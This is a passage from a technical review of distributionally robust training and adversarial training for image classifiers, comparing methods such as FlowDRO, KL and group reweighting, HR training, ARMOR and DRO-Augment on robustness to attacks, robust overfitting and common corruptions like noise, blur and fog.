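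A neural network computes a velocity for every position and time, and $T(x)$ is the point $x$ reaches by following those velocities. The flow is invertible, so it sends different images to different points, and it turns one continuous distribution into another. Xu and colleagues build the flow from a sequence of blocks trained one after another. They prove that when $P$ has a density, searching over maps is equivalent to solving the penalised problem over distributions.

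They argue against discrete worst distributions on computational and statistical grounds. Finding the discrete solution exactly can require a linear program whose number of variables grows with the square of the number of training points. With 5,000 images, roughly one MNIST class, the program already has tens of millions of variables. The solution also specifies where to move only the training points, so in problems where the optimal decision rule comes directly from the two worst distributions, the rule is undefined on any new point. Smoothing it with a Gaussian kernel defines it everywhere but loses the guarantee that it is optimal.

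Neither part applies fully to WRM. WRM solves no linear program, its adversary can start from any test image, and a neural network classifies every possible input, whether or not the training adversary reached it. For a classifier, FlowDRO differs in that all images share one map. Each image still has a single destination, but similar images tend to move in similar ways, and the map learned from the training set applies directly to new images. Sharing a map also restricts the adversary, since a smooth map may be unable to exploit a weakness specific to one image that a separate search would find.

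Xu and colleagues think Sinkhorn DRO is better suited to low-dimensional problems because its worst-case distribution is built from kernels around the training points. Isotropic noise rarely points along the loss gradient of an image, which is consistent with their view.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, classifiers trained with FlowDRO reportedly have a slight advantage over those trained with WRM at attack budgets below about 0.2, except on a two-class version of CIFAR-10, and a marked advantage at larger budgets. A better worst-case distribution should make the gap widen in this way, but so would moving the training images further on average, as the MNIST results for UDR suggested. The curves are evidence for the continuous map itself only if both adversaries moved the training images equally far. The natural control would be a WRM network trained with a smaller $\gamma$ for the larger budgets.

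## Training that reweights images, alone and combined with perturbation

Sinkhorn DRO reweights noisy copies of each training image, while reweighting DRO reweights the unaltered images. An f-divergence (another name for a φ-divergence) limits how uneven the adversary's weights $r_i$ can become:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{r\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(r_i)\le\delta,\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i=1.$$

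Here $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so equal weights cost nothing. Choosing $f(r)=r\ln r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and the worst weights then grow exponentially with the loss:

$$r_i\ \propto\ e^{\ell_i/\tau}.$$

The budget $\delta$ determines $\tau$. A larger budget gives a smaller $\tau$ and more uneven weights.

Take four images and $\tau=1$. ERM gives each a weight of 25%.

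| Image | Clean loss | Weight from clean losses | Loss after a small attack | Weight from attacked losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 8% | 0.2 | 5% |
| B | 0.1 | 8% | 1.9 | 28% |
| C | 0.5 | 12% | 0.8 | 9% |
| D | 2.3 | 72% | 2.6 | 57% |

Weighting the images by their clean losses raises the average clean loss from 0.75 to 1.73 and uses a KL budget of 0.49. Image B gets only 8% of the weight, although a small perturbation would make its loss almost as high as D's. Each parameter update uses gradients only at the four original images, so the model is never trained on the perturbed version of B.

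Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023), in *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, tested KL reweighting alone on CIFAR-10. Under a PGD attack with a very small Euclidean budget of 0.1, the model trained this way misclassified 38.1% of images, compared with 35.4% for the model trained with ERM.

### When reweighting returns the ordinary classifier

In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) prove three theorems that cast doubt on whether reweighting protects classifiers against changes in how common different images are.

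The first concerns the error rate. Every error counts the same, so the adversary has no reason to prefer one misclassified image to another and raises the weight of all of them equally. The worst-case error $\rho$ therefore depends only on the ordinary error $e$. For the KL divergence it solves

$$\rho\ln\frac{\rho}{e}+(1-\rho)\ln\frac{1-\rho}{1-e}=\delta.$$

With $\delta=0.5$, an ordinary error of 5% gives a worst-case error of about 38%, and 10% gives about 50%. Worst-case error rises with ordinary error until it reaches 100%, so choosing a classifier by either measure gives the same answer.

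Training uses a surrogate loss instead, and the second theorem covers cross-entropy and similar losses. It assumes that $f$ is differentiable, that the classifier can be any function, and that the training distribution is fully known. Under these assumptions, some solution of the reweighted problem makes the same predictions as the best possible classifier for the training distribution, which ERM is also meant to find.

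The third theorem has weaker conditions. It applies to any model with a single real-valued output, including a deep network for two classes, and to a finite training set. Wherever reweighted training comes to rest, ERM with a steeper loss could come to rest as well. The KL case shows why. At the final parameters $\tau$ is a fixed number, and

$$\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\tau}\,\nabla_\theta\ell_i=\nabla_\theta\sum_i \tau\,e^{\ell_i/\tau},$$

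so the network is at a stationary point of ERM with the loss $\tau e^{\ell/\tau}$. For the usual two-class loss $\ln(1+e^{-t})$, where $t$ is the lead of the true class, and $\tau=1$, this is $1+e^{-t}$. An image with the wrong label, on which the network is confident of the right one, might have $t=-5$. Its loss is 5.0 under ERM and 149 under the steeper loss, so a few such images can dominate training.

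The theorems show that nothing in the objective favours a classifier that is more accurate after the distribution shifts. Reweighting can still produce a different network from ERM, because real networks have limited capacity and a steeper loss can change which classifier training reaches. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear models, KL reweighting had a higher ordinary error than ERM on all eight datasets when the assumed shift was in class frequencies.

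### Weights for groups of images

The adversary in these theorems can weight each image independently. Hu and colleagues sort the training images into groups and require the adversary to give every image in a group the same weight. The groups can be classes, subclasses, or the places where people took the photographs. They assume that the groups may become more or less common, while the images within each group stay as they are.

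This can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose that 90% of images belong to one group and 10% to another. Classifier A errs on 10% of each group, while classifier B errs on 5% of the large group and 40% of the small one. B has the lower ordinary error, 8.5% against 10%. With the Pearson divergence, $f(r)=(r-1)^2$, and a moderate budget, the worst-case error is

$$\text{ordinary error}+\sqrt{\delta}\times(\text{standard deviation of error across groups}).$$

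At $\delta=0.5$ this is 10% for A and 15.9% for B. The adversary can only raise the small group's share from 10% to 31%, which hurts only B. It can no longer pick out B's errors individually.

Hu and colleagues tested this on unaltered MNIST images, merging the ten digits into two classes and using the original digits as groups. ERM misclassified 13.3% of test images, image-level KL reweighting 13.7%, and group reweighting 17.3%. When the digits' frequencies could shift within a KL budget of 0.5, the worst-case errors were 22.6%, 23.2% and 19.9%, respectively. Compared with ERM, group reweighting therefore reduced worst-case error under the shift it was designed for, but raised ordinary test error by four points.

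Group DRO takes the restriction to its limit by minimising the loss of whichever group is worst. Chiu and Ma (2022), in *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples*, combine it with adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y)\Big],$$

where $P_g$ is the distribution of images in group $g$. Each training step draws a group at random, perturbs a batch from it in five gradient steps and multiplies the group's weight by an exponential of the loss. It then rescales all the weights to sum to one and updates the network in proportion to the group's weight. The weight also scales the steps of the attack, so that groups with high losses meet stronger perturbations.

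Two of the three datasets contain misleading cues. Waterbirds shows landbirds and waterbirds against land and water backgrounds, and only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. CelebA contains celebrity faces grouped by hair colour and sex, with 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. In CIFAR-10, each class is a group. All three experiments used a small maximum-norm perturbation budget of 2/255.

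| Dataset and accuracy (%) | ERM | Adversarial training | Group DRO | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean, average | 92.8 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 92.0 |
| CIFAR-10, clean, worst group | 87.2 | 84.0 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
| CIFAR-10, attacked, average | 73.4 | 87.0 | 67.3 | 88.2 |
| CIFAR-10, attacked, worst group | 53.7 | 77.0 | 53.6 | 79.2 |
| Waterbirds, clean, average | 97.3 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
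| Waterbirds, clean, worst group | 73.5 | 75.2 | 86.2 | 89.1 |
| Waterbirds, attacked, average | 0.0 | 38.3 | 0.6 | 33.6 |
| Waterbirds, attacked, worst group | 2.2 | 55.5 | 17.8 | 64.5 |
| CelebA, clean, average | 95.8 | 96.0 | 94.8 | 95.2 |
| CelebA, clean, worst group | 70.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| CelebA, attacked, average | 73.0 | 95.1 | 36.1 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, attacked, worst group | 1.6 | 37.7 | 5.5 | 83.8 |

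On Waterbirds and CelebA, group DRO raised clean worst-group accuracy by 13 to 16 points, and adversarial training raised it by two or three. Under attack, adversarial training helped more than group DRO. Group DRO alone had lower average accuracy under attack than ERM on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and near zero on Waterbirds. Combining the two methods gave the highest worst-group accuracy under attack on all three datasets.

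The accuracies under attack should be treated with caution. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy is higher than average accuracy for all four methods, by a small margin for ERM and a large one for the other three, which is impossible for one network under one attack. In Chiu and Ma's CIFAR-10 experiment at 8/255, adversarial training kept 79.2% average accuracy. This is higher than the best AutoAttack score on RobustBench, so their test attack must have been weak. Even a weak attack can show that a network is vulnerable, so the failures of group DRO alone are more credible than the successes of the combination.

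The worst-group figures are also unstable. ERM's clean accuracy on the worst CIFAR-10 class is 87.2% in the 2/255 experiment and 66.1% in the 8/255 one, although the perturbation budget should not affect ERM training. This 21-point gap is larger than the combination's ten-point lead over adversarial training on the worst class under attack at 8/255 (61.3% against 51.4%). The combination's average accuracy under attack was 1.5 points lower than adversarial training's.

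Fakorede, Nirala and Atsague (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, note that adversarial training does the most harm to classes that are already hard to classify. This is a reason to weight some images more than others.

### Reweighting the perturbed images

A more general way to combine reweighting with perturbation is to perturb each image first and then base its weight on the loss of the perturbed image. In the four-image example, this raises the weight of image B from 8% to 28%.

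Bennouna and colleagues do this in holistic robust (HR) training. Write $L_i$ for the highest loss within the per-image budget of image $i$, and $L_{\max}$ for the highest loss on any possible image. With no allowance for corrupted training data, HR training minimises

$$\max_{d\ge0}\ \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^n d_iL_i+d_0L_{\max}\Big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ln\frac{1}{n\,d_i}\le r,\quad \sum_{i=0}^n d_i=1.$$

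At $r=0$ every $d_i$ equals $1/n$, and the objective is the same as in ordinary adversarial training. A third parameter, $\alpha$, lets the adversary move up to a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight onto the worst possible image, to allow for mislabelled or otherwise corrupted training data. In practice, each step runs PGD on a batch, uses the highest loss in the batch for $L_{\max}$, solves for the weights and updates the network. On CIFAR-10 this took under 6% longer than PGD training.

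The radius $r$ accounts for the difference between a finite training set and the distribution it came from. Bennouna and colleagues prove that for $\alpha>0$, with probability $1-e^{-rn+O(1)}$, the HR loss is at least as large as the loss on attacked test data for all networks at once. The $O(1)$ term does not depend on the number of parameters, but it depends on the size of the space of possible images, so it could be very large for photographs.

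The comparison used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a Euclidean perturbation budget of 0.1, a fifth of the usual 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image, changes each colour value by less than half a step on the 0–255 scale. The table gives test error in per cent.

| Training | Clean | Attacked | Attacked, 25% of training data | Attacked, 25% of training data, 10% of labels wrong |
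|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 52.2 |
| KL reweighting | 9.0 | 38.1 | 43.9 | 49.9 |
| PGD training | 10.6 | 20.2 | 33.8 | 40.6 |
| TRADES | 13.9 | 32.8 | 43.3 | 49.7 |
| HR training | 9.0 | 18.5 | 33.0 | 36.6 |

HR training beat PGD training by 1.7 points with the full data and by 4.0 points when some labels were wrong. Most of HR training's advantage over ERM comes from perturbation, since KL reweighting alone gave no protection. TRADES did surprisingly badly, beating ERM under attack by only 2.6 points with the full data, so it may have been poorly tuned. All these attacks used ten steps of PGD, and the results don't cover large perturbations.

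*Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* defines a distance with the two operations built in:

$$D^c(Q\,\|\,P)=\min_{\eta}\big\{D(\eta\,\|\,P)+C(\eta,Q)\big\}.$$

The adversary first reweights $P$ into an intermediate distribution $\eta$, at a cost $D$, and then moves the images of $\eta$ to reach $Q$, at a transport cost $C$. The resulting training methods go by the name ARMOR. With the KL divergence, the worst-case loss within a budget $\varepsilon$ is

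$$\min_{\lambda>0}\ \Big\{\lambda\varepsilon+\lambda\ln\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{L_i^{\lambda}/\lambda}\Big)\Big\},$$

where $L_i^\lambda$ is the highest loss minus $\lambda$ times the cost of moving image $i$. The weights are again exponential, now in the penalised attacked loss. With another family, the α-divergences, images whose loss falls below a moving threshold temporarily get no weight at all.

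The CIFAR experiments follow the settings of Bui and colleagues, with small perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. UDR is their version of PGD training with a soft limit on movement.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.4% | 42.5% | 72.4% | 39.3% |
| UDR | 81.7% | 48.4% | 73.5% | 41.9% |
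| UDR with reweighting | 80.3% | 48.6% | 70.5% | 43.8% |
| TRADES | 80.8% | 49.1% | 68.1% | 46.7% |
| TRADES with reweighting | 80.8% | 51.8% | 67.1% | 49.9% |
| MART | 81.9% | 48.2% | 68.1% | 44.8% |
| MART with reweighting | 81.0% | 50.6% | 65.5% | 50.2% |

Reweighting raised accuracy under AutoAttack in all six pairs, by 0.2 to 5.4 points. The smallest gain was for UDR on CIFAR-10. That pair is the best controlled because its baseline was rerun, while the PGD, TRADES and MART figures came from the earlier paper. The rerun scored 48.4%, compared with 44.8% in the original, and its clean accuracy was almost five points lower. The 3.6-point difference between the two runs is larger than the gain from adding reweighting to TRADES or MART on CIFAR-10.

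An MNIST comparison in the same paper separates the effect of reweighting from that of adding clean images to training. Under a 40-step PGD attack, PGD training reached 97.10% accuracy, and the α-divergence version of ARMOR reached 97.31%. Adding clean images to ARMOR's training raised its accuracy to 98.05%, so most of the gain over PGD training came from the clean images.

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, prove that these objectives behave well as the training set grows. Their simpler result covers adversaries that only move images, including those with a soft limit. Let $V$ be the lowest worst-case loss that training could achieve on the true distribution and $V_n$ the lowest on $n$ training images. If the loss lies between 0 and $\beta$ and does not change too steeply with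 the image, then for any $a>0$

$$\Pr\big(V-V_n\ge 2D_n+a\big)\le e^{-2a^2n/\beta^2},$$

and the same bound holds for $V_n-V$. With 50,000 images, $\beta=10$ and $a=0.1$, the probability is below 0.005%. The difficulty lies in $D_n$, which measures how flexible the network is and could be large for a deep one. The version with reweighting has further terms, one of which covers the chance that a class is too rare in the training set. These theorems say that the training objective approaches its true value. They do not compare reweighted training with plain adversarial training, and they concern loss, which can rank networks differently from accuracy.

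### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images falls late in training while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) observed this on four datasets in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. The table gives the lowest test error under PGD during training, followed by the test error under PGD at the end.

| Dataset | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm |
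|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.0% → 45.6% | 25.2% → 26.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% → 51.4% | 28.4% → 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% → 78.6% | 56.8% → 62.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% → 85.5% | 63.0% → 94.8% |

The maximum-norm budgets were 8/255 (4/255 on ImageNet), and the Euclidean budgets were about 0.5 (0.3 on ImageNet). On CIFAR-10 the decline began shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and smoother schedules and larger networks did not prevent it. Rice and colleagues stopped plain PGD training at its best point and got 43.2% error, about the same as the 43.4% published for TRADES, which also relied on an early checkpoint.

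*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 is much milder at a perturbation budget of 2/255 than at larger budgets up to 8/255.

Bennouna and colleagues explain it by splitting the gap between test and training loss under attack into two parts:

$$G_{\text{adversarial}}=G_{\text{ERM}}+G_{\text{shift}},\qquad G_{\text{shift}}\ge0.$$

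$G_{\text{ERM}}$ is the gap that ERM would have if it trained on the perturbed images as fixed data. $G_{\text{shift}}$ is the extra test loss that arises because the attacker targets this particular network rather than one trained on another sample of images. The proof requires a balance between network and adversary that holds for convex losses but not generally for neural networks. It also compares losses only at the end of training, so it explains why the gap is wide but not why test accuracy peaks and then declines.

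The result suggests that a distributional objective has to allow for sampling error, and that moving images further is not enough. The severe overfitting of UDR in long training runs fits this. To test whether reweighting helps, Bennouna and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs at 8/255 and set their results beside those of Rice and colleagues:

| Training | Lowest test error under PGD | Error at the end |
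|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 46.8% | 53.9% |
| PGD training with early stopping | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| TRADES | 48.8% | 52.0% |
| HR training | 47.8% | 49.6% |

Reweighting cut the decline from about 7 points to 1.8, and the test loss fell throughout training. But the final HR network's error was still 2.7 points higher than that of PGD training with early stopping. In this experiment, reweighting therefore reduced robust overfitting but did not produce a more robust network. Bennouna and colleagues reply that early stopping may be unreliable on smaller datasets, because PGD's error changes steeply around its best point. That is plausible, but here early stopping lost only 0.2 points. The experiment also set $\alpha=0$, which their guarantee does not cover, and did not include AutoAttack.

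Other work on reweighting is similarly mixed. *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2023) states that earlier weighting schemes only partly reduce robust overfitting. *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond* (2022) finds that when the adversary is too weak to cause overfitting, most perturbed training images have small losses. Large losses may therefore cause the overfitting, in which case DRO would be adding weight to the wrong images. Yet Bennouna and colleagues list that paper's own remedy among the methods that favour images with large losses.

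*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports eliminating robust overfitting without reweighting, by giving the attacker a different objective from the network's. The attacker searches directly for misclassifications instead of maximising the training loss. This result suggests that the mismatch between loss and accuracy is a possible cause of robust overfitting. As of May 2026, *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still describes robust overfitting as a central failure of adversarial training that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

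Weights based on one attack can be wrong for another, because an image that withstands the training attack gets little weight even if a different attack would succeed on it. *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (2021) found that networks trained with such weights could be less robust to attacks not used in training than networks trained without reweighting. ARMOR's gains against AutoAttack are therefore better evidence for reweighting than any result obtained with PGD alone.

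## Visible image corruptions such as noise, blur and fog

Corruptions such as noise, blur and fog come from the camera, the weather or a compression program, whereas an attacker chooses a perturbation to mislead the classifier. CIFAR-10-C applies 15 such corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images at five severities each. Most of them are plainly visible and change the pixel values much more than a standard attack does, yet ordinary networks still classify well under some of them.

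### Distance moved and accuracy lost

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, measured the Euclidean distance between clean and corrupted images. The average over all 75 combinations of corruption and severity is 5.1, about ten times the usual attack budget of 0.5. Only the mildest defocus blur, at 0.43, falls within that budget.

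The table lists some of these distances beside the accuracy of an ERM-trained ResNet-18 on the same dataset, all at the highest severity. The accuracy figures come from *DRO-Augment Framework* (Hu, Mukherjee and Paschalidis, 2025).

| Corruption | Euclidean distance | ERM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 12.95 | 91.3% |
| Snow | 12.17 | 77.0% |
| Fog | 10.20 | 71.8% |
| Contrast | 9.51 | 36.2% |
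| Gaussian noise | 5.34 | 24.9% |
| Elastic distortion | 4.76 | 75.6% |
| Defocus blur | 2.98 | 57.1% |
| JPEG compression | 2.38 | 72.1% |

Brightening an image moves it 26 times as far as a standard attack does, but lowers this network's accuracy by only four points. An attack of length 0.5 reduces an ERM network's accuracy to zero.

The direction of the change explains most of this. An attack follows the loss gradient, whereas random noise has only a tiny component along it. At the highest severity, Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 0.096 per colour value, so it moves the image only about 0.1 along the gradient, although its total length is 5.34.

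Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and 0.1 away. An attack slightly longer than 0.1 always succeeds, while the severe noise crosses the boundary in about 15% of draws. If training moves the boundary out to 0.2, the noise crosses it in only 2% of draws. Training against an adversary with a tiny budget can therefore make a network much more robust to noise of length 5. Kireev and colleagues cite an earlier version of this argument for Gaussian noise and suggest that a similar mechanism works for other corruptions.

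The calculation doesn't cover brightness or fog, which change the pixels in a structured way. Ordinary photographs already vary in brightness, so a network has probably learned to ignore it. Distance is a poor guide to how difficult such corruptions are. For elastic distortion, the distance falls from 7.37 to 4.76 as severity rises. LPIPS, the neural measure of image similarity, follows the network's error rate more closely than Euclidean distance does for every category except noise.

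Robustness to corruptions can also differ from robustness to attacks within one kind of network. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), narrowing an internal layer of vision transformers (a newer type of image network) lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 77.2% to 50.2%. Clean accuracy also fell, while accuracy under attack was low at every width.

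### The best training budget for corruptions

Early studies disagreed about whether adversarial training helps against corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) found that ordinary maximum-norm adversarial training could make networks perform much worse on corrupted images, especially those with fog and contrast corruptions, and noted two earlier studies that had found improvements. Kireev and colleagues point out that most of this work used published robust networks without retraining them, so their perturbation budgets were ones chosen for adversarial attacks.

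They trained a ResNet-18 at a range of budgets instead. For Euclidean budgets, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was:

| Training budget | 0 (ERM) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

In the Euclidean norm, the best training budget for corruptions is a fifth of the one normally used for attacks. In the maximum norm, it is an eighth. Training at 1/255 gives 82.7% accuracy on corrupted images, while training at the standard 8/255 gives 73.8%, slightly worse than ERM. Kireev and colleagues attribute the decline to lost clean accuracy, which also lowers corruption accuracy. At the best Euclidean budget, clean accuracy is 93.6%, compared with 95.1% for ERM. They chose the budgets using the test corruptions, which could have inflated the results, but using four separate validation corruptions led to the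 same choices on CIFAR-10.

The average hides large differences between corruptions:

| Corruption | ERM | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.5 | Best budget tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 0.2 |
| Impulse noise | 51.5% | 75.1% | 79.7% | 0.5 |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 77.2% | 81.5% | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 79.1% | 82.3% | 80.0% | 0.1 |
| JPEG compression | 79.3% | 90.2% | 86.7% | 0.08 |
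| Brightness | 93.3% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 0 |
| Fog | 88.5% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 0 |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 0 |

Adversarial training with a budget of 0.1 improves accuracy on twelve of the fifteen corruptions and reduces it on brightness, fog and contrast. The losses on fog and contrast are large and grow with every increase in the budget, starting from 0.01. Kireev and colleagues write that adversarial training helps in each of the four categories (noise, blur, weather and digital). Their figures for single corruptions don't quite support this for weather, where accuracy on snow, frost, fog and brightness averages 86.3% under ERM and 85.8% at a budget of 0.1.

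The lower accuracy on fog and contrast probably comes from the same insensitivity that helps against noise. If two photographs have similar average colours, cutting their contrast to a tenth cuts the distance between them to about a tenth, so images that were 4 apart end up about 0.4 apart. A network that has learned to ignore changes of length 0.5 may then ignore the difference between them.

The large gain from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 doesn't carry over to the bigger photographs in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Adversarial training at the best Euclidean perturbation budget raised accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. AugMix, a data augmentation method that blends several altered copies of each training image, reached 59.3% when its training loss included a term that rewards consistent predictions.

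Training with Gaussian noise is a strong baseline on both datasets if half of each batch stays clean. It reached 85.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 55.2% on the corrupted ImageNet-100, though the comparison favours it because Gaussian noise is one of the test corruptions. Adding noise to every training image did worse, with 80.5% and 46.7%. The CIFAR-10 network trained with noise on every image had its lowest loss at almost exactly the training noise level and a higher loss on cleaner images. Because the result depends so much on how the noise is added, the lack of a noise baseline in the Sinkhorn sampler experiments is more of a problem.

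More recent work has mostly compared robust networks with each other or trained directly on corruptions. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) reports an adversarial training variant that beats standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10-C at every severity, by 0.57 points on average. This gain is much smaller than the 9-point difference Kireev and colleagues got by changing the perturbation budget from 8/255 to 1/255.

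*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned networks on blurred or noisy images. It calls this adversarial training, although the method does not search for worst-case perturbations. Accuracy rose on the corruption family used in training, with no benefit or harm to the others. Adversarial training with a small perturbation budget had a much broader effect on CIFAR-10, where it improved accuracy on twelve corruptions, none of which were used in training.

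### DRO-Augment

DRO-Augment joins data augmentation to a Wasserstein robust term. With $A(x_i)$ for the augmented version of image $i$, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;A(x_i),y_i)+\rho\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x\ell(\theta;A(x_i),y_i)\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}.$$

The second term is the approximation of Wasserstein DRO for a small budget $\rho$. Each training step augments a batch, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, adds a penalty on the size of that gradient to the loss, and updates the network on the total, without an inner search for high-loss images.

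The published algorithm averages the gradient norms, which is the case $q=1$, or Wasserstein order infinity. This makes it a first-order version of ordinary adversarial training, so the results do not test a shared budget.

Hu and colleagues combined the penalty with three augmentation methods: Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels; AugMix; and NoisyMix, which blends the network's internal features and injects noise. They trained a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with each method and tested it on the corrupted versions. Each cell gives accuracy without and with the penalty.

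| Augmentation | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% (without only) | 74.4% (without only) | 77.5% (without only) | 47.9% → 49.2% |
| Mixup | 95.4% → 95.0% | 79.7% → 81.2% | 79.7% → 79.9% | 52.6% → 54.1% |
| AugMix | 95.6% → 96.1% | 87.1% → 88.2% | 77.4% → 77.8% | 61.3% → 62.8% |
| NoisyMix | 95.4% → 95.2% | 91.2% → 91.7% | 79.6% → 79.8% | 71.0% → 71.6% |

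Augmentation accounts for between 76% and 98% of the total improvement across both datasets, and its share is largest with NoisyMix, the strongest method. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMix alone raises ERM's accuracy by 12.7 points, and the robust term adds another 1.1. In a separate test on CIFAR-100-C, adding the consistency term to AugMix's altered images raised accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the robust term.

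Adding small-budget adversarial training to augmentation has a similar effect. Kireev and colleagues added it to AugMix and raised CIFAR-10-C accuracy from about 87% to 88.3%, or from 88.6% to 89.0% when AugMix included its consistency term. Hu and colleagues include no adversarial training baseline, so it is unclear whether their penalty, which takes less compute, gives lower accuracy than adversarial training. It might do so without augmentation, since Kireev and colleagues got 78.3% on CIFAR-10-C with a gradient penalty alone, a gain over ERM less than half that of adversarial training. The two methods are nearly equivalent, however, when the budget is small enough.

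The robust term's effect on single corruptions is less consistent than its effect on the average. With Mixup on CIFAR-10-C, accuracy rose by 7.5 points on Gaussian noise but fell on brightness, fog and contrast, the same three corruptions on which adversarial training lowered accuracy. With Mixup on CIFAR-100-C, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on Gaussian noise and rose by more than two points on both fog and contrast. Hu and colleagues give standard deviations for their attack results but not for these, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.

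They ran attacks only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, using 20 steps of PGD in the maximum norm. At 8/255 the accuracies were:

| Training | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.7% | 9.4% |
| Mixup | 30.5% → 37.5% | 18.4% → 23.2% |
| AugMix | 52.6% → 58.9% | 25.0% → 30.9% |
| NoisyMix | 72.8% → 80.9% | 28.7% → 33.5% |

The robust term matters more here than for corruptions. With AugMix on Fashion-MNIST, augmentation contributes 15.6 points and the robust term adds another 5.9.

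The MNIST results are hard to believe. The ERM network scores 9.74% at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. The MNIST test set contains 974 eights among 10,000 digits, so a network that labeled every image "8" would get the same score. In the Sinkhorn sampler experiments, an ERM network still classified 96.5% of digits correctly under PGD at 0.05, or about 13/255, so something other than the perturbation size probably caused the low score in the new experiment. Even if the new results are correct, 80.9% at 8/255 is far below the roughly 94% that PGD-trained MNIST networks kept under PGD at 0.3, a budget nearly ten times as large.

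### Whether a Wasserstein ball contains the corruptions

One argument for Wasserstein DRO is that its guarantee covers every distribution within the budget, including ones that no attacker produced. Covering severe Gaussian noise on all CIFAR-10 images would require a budget of about 5.3. Matching noisy images to clean images other than their originals in the optimal transport plan would barely lower this figure, because random noise is nearly perpendicular to the difference between any two photographs.

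A ball of that radius contains perturbations far more harmful than noise, including every one that changes each colour value by up to 24 levels, three times the standard attack budget. Attacks of 20 levels already made the PGD-trained and UDR networks of Bui and colleagues misclassify over 90% of images. Training against the worst case in such a ball would mean training against attacks that current networks can hardly withstand, even though small-budget training already handles noise fairly well. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, corruption accuracy also peaked at a small budget, 0.1, whose ball contains almost none of the corruptions, and it was below ERM's at a budget of 1.

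The first-order penalty in DRO-Augment is even further from covering these corruptions. Its justification requires $\rho$ to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.0045 for 50,000 training images. The theory doesn't specify the constant of proportionality, but that constant would have to exceed 1,000 for $\rho$ to reach the average corruption distance of 5.1. Since the guarantee doesn't extend to the corrupted images, the method's gains must come from a flatter loss near the training images.

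A budget shared across images can cover severe corruption if only some images are corrupted. At order 1, a budget of 0.5 covers a distribution in which 9% of images have the severe Gaussian noise, because $0.5/5.34\approx0.09$. At order 2 the share is $0.25/28.5$, or just under 1%, and at order infinity it is zero. A camera that occasionally produces a very noisy frame fits this case, but CIFAR-10-C does not, because it corrupts every image. The adversary in training can also use the same budget for more harmful changes.

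*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (2025) tested partial shifts of this kind by perturbing a random 10% to 30% of training digits and twice that share of test digits. Wasserstein DRO beat ERM in nearly all settings. The training data for both methods included perturbed digits, so the experiment doesn't show that a Wasserstein ball around clean images would have been enough to handle the shift.

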